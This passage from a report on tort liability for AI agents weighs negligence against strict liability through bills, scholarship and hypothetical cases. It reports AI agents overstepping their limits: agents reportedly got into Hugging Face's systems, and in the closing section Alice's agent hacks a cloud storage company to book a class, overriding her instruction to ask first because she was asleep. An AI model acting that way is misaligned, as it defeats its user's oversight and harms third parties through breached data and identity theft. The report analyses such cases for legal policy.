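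The developer's test is close to negligence, so it would avoid much of the problem of proving intent in the lawsuits over OpenAI's agents. A claimant would not have to show that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and could instead point to missing safeguards on models that OpenAI was testing precisely because they could hack. The operator's test requires actual knowledge, so a travel agency surprised by its agent would seldom be liable under it. The hotel's £1,440 claim would also fall well short of the CFAA's existing $5,000 minimum, unless the bill lowers that minimum.

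The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent was defending existing law, but his words would fit strict liability equally well because they don't mention carelessness.

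#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The proposal is a draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If it became law in that form, a developer could no longer defeat a claim by pointing to its tests and safeguards alone. Whether it helped the hotel would depend on the final text, especially on whether purely financial loss counted as harm.

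A fourth text, the Trump America AI Act, gives deployers a larger role. This Senate discussion draft from March would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### The case for liability without fault

The argument for strict liability starts with accidents that care does not prevent. In the earlier example, an operator that checked every irreversible action still caused two serious errors a year, which cost strangers $1,200. Under negligence law the strangers bear that loss, although the operator benefits from the agent. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move this risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit.

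Liability without fault could also change how much people use agents. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence rules encourage people to take care but give them no reason to do less of a risky activity once they are careful enough. Suppose the agent saves its operator $1,000 a year compared with a clerk who makes no serious mistakes, but does $1,200 of harm to strangers even when the operator is careful. Under negligence law, the operator doesn't have to pay for that harm, so it uses the agent. If it had to pay, it would keep the clerk.

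Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is concerned about much larger losses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which American law already imposes strict liability. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, and require developers to carry insurance. Stanciuc also reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable under current law.

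The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group on risks from advanced technology, has turned a similar argument into a model bill for American states. The group argues that frontier AI should be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity because the risk of grave harm is high, reasonable care can't remove it, and a few companies make the profits. In its summary of the bill, the group adds that victims can't prove carelessness when only those companies have access to the evidence about design and training.

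Existing American law fits this description only in part. The Restatement (Third) of Torts requires that the activity pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and that it not be in common use. A model that could help someone build a bioweapon might qualify. An agent that books hotels poses no such physical risk, and similar agents are common in offices. The institute's summary of the bill also focuses on catastrophes such as mass casualties and crippled infrastructure, so the bill would probably do little for someone harmed by a cancelled booking.

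The institute has also drafted a separate product liability bill that is more relevant to everyday accidents. Under it, a frontier developer counts as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else has substantially altered it (Future of Life Institute). Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed, and the bill would void contracts that pass a developer's liability to other businesses (Future of Life Institute).

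Anat Lior, another law professor, would instead place strict liability on the person an AI system works for. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares the system to an employee and holds that person liable without fault. This would be a much bigger change for the travel agency than the model bills, because the agent works for the agency. The choice of who is liable matters because a developer can improve a model for all its customers at once, but only the operator knows that a particular login gives access to strangers' bookings.

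### The case for keeping negligence

Strict liability can discourage operators from using a safer agent if it applies only to software. Suppose the clerk in Shavell's comparison is careful but still makes three serious errors a year, which cost strangers a total of $1,800. Using the agent would reduce that harm to $1,200 and save the operator $1,000. But if the operator had to pay for the agent's unavoidable errors and not for the clerk's, the $1,200 in liability would exceed the savings. The operator would keep the clerk, and more people would lose their bookings.

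Lawyers in IMDA's group raised other objections. A quarry operator can estimate how far its explosions reach, but harm from an agent may spread widely and unpredictably, so companies might avoid useful markets. Users who never had to pay for the harm might also use agents recklessly. And a company that had invested in testing would be liable on the same terms as one that hadn't. Other members replied that a careful company still chose to release something it knew to be unpredictable. A company with better safeguards should also have fewer accidents to pay for, which weakens the objection about testing.

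Small operators such as travel agencies have good reason to worry, because they can't inspect the model, can't spread one large loss over millions of customers, and may find that their insurance excludes AI. Makers of free models face a similar difficulty, since they earn nothing from the businesses that build on those models. Axios asks which company should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in someone else's cloud and the agent harms another company.

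Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law step by step, through his wider duty of care and his malfunction rule. These changes would address two of the strongest complaints about negligence, that it leaves a gap for financial loss and that it is hard to prove, while a developer that had been careful could still avoid liability. The UKJT is also fairly confident in existing law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a similar view of causation. He disputes that AI's unpredictability defeats the ordinary rules, a claim many scholars use to argue for a special regime.

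Negligence law doesn't compensate someone harmed by an agent if its developer and operator both took proper care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The law accepts the same gap when a careful driver's brakes fail, and many countries deal with those accidents through insurance. Whether agents should be subject to liability without fault depends largely on how many losses remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, and nobody has good figures for that yet.

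IMDA's group discussed several compromises. Legislators could impose strict liability only for high-risk uses or only when a business sells an agent to consumers. They could also cap the amount or allow claims only from people close to the accident. Limiting who can claim would address Cardozo's fear of unlimited claims and still cover the walking club, because the agent itself cancelled the club's rooms.

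### Alice's agent under each rule

The choice of rule matters a lot to the people harmed, as the hypothetical case from IMDA's group shows. Alice's agent, from company Y, hacks into her cloud storage company, Z, to book a class. The victims are Z and those of its other customers who lose money to identity theft.

Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact step. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the hack was a high-impact step, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up. In its terms of use, Y warned that the agent might act unexpectedly and made users responsible for whatever it did. Z had taken the usual security measures.

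In a negligence claim, Z and its customers would have to examine each company in turn. The model's developer might have failed to train the model to follow instructions or refuse illegal acts. Y might have tested the agent too little. The company that supplied the browser tool has a good defence, because the tool did what the agent asked. Alice probably took as much care as a reasonable non-technical user would. Even if her instruction could have been better, the agent's reasoning, if accurate, suggests it would have ignored a better one too.

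The victims would also have to show that Y or the developer had a close enough relationship with them to owe a duty, and that hacking was a foreseeable kind of harm from a personal assistant. Y's disclaimer doesn't bind the victims, because they never agreed to it. If every company had taken reasonable care, the victims would recover nothing in negligence.

| Rule | Z, the storage company | Z's customers |
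|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Must prove a duty and carelessness | The same, and that the leak led to the identity theft |
| Strict liability for developers | Could win without proving carelessness if the rule covers financial loss | The same, but must still link the leak to the theft |
| EU directive | No claim, because it is a company | No claim for the leak or the stolen money alone |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly no claim, because it is not an individual | Possible claim if the agent was defective |
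| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possible claim if the developer left out reasonable safeguards | Less certain, because the CFAA mainly covers losses connected with the computer itself |
| CLAIM Act draft | Could win even if the developer took care, depending on the losses covered | The same |

The EU directive imposes strict liability, but it wouldn't help the customers here because Alice's agent injured nobody and destroyed no private data. The AI LEAD Act requires more proof than strict liability does, but it could give the customers a claim because it counts financial loss as harm.

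Strict liability would not settle how companies should share the cost either. The group considered letting victims claim from any of several companies, which would then split it. It also considered naming one company to pay first and recover from the others later, but found it hard to say which one.

The UK has adopted a rule of that kind for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The rule works because every car on the road must be insured. Alice's agent doesn't have to be, so if Y were a start-up with no assets and an insurance policy that excluded AI, Z could win its case against Y and still not be paid.
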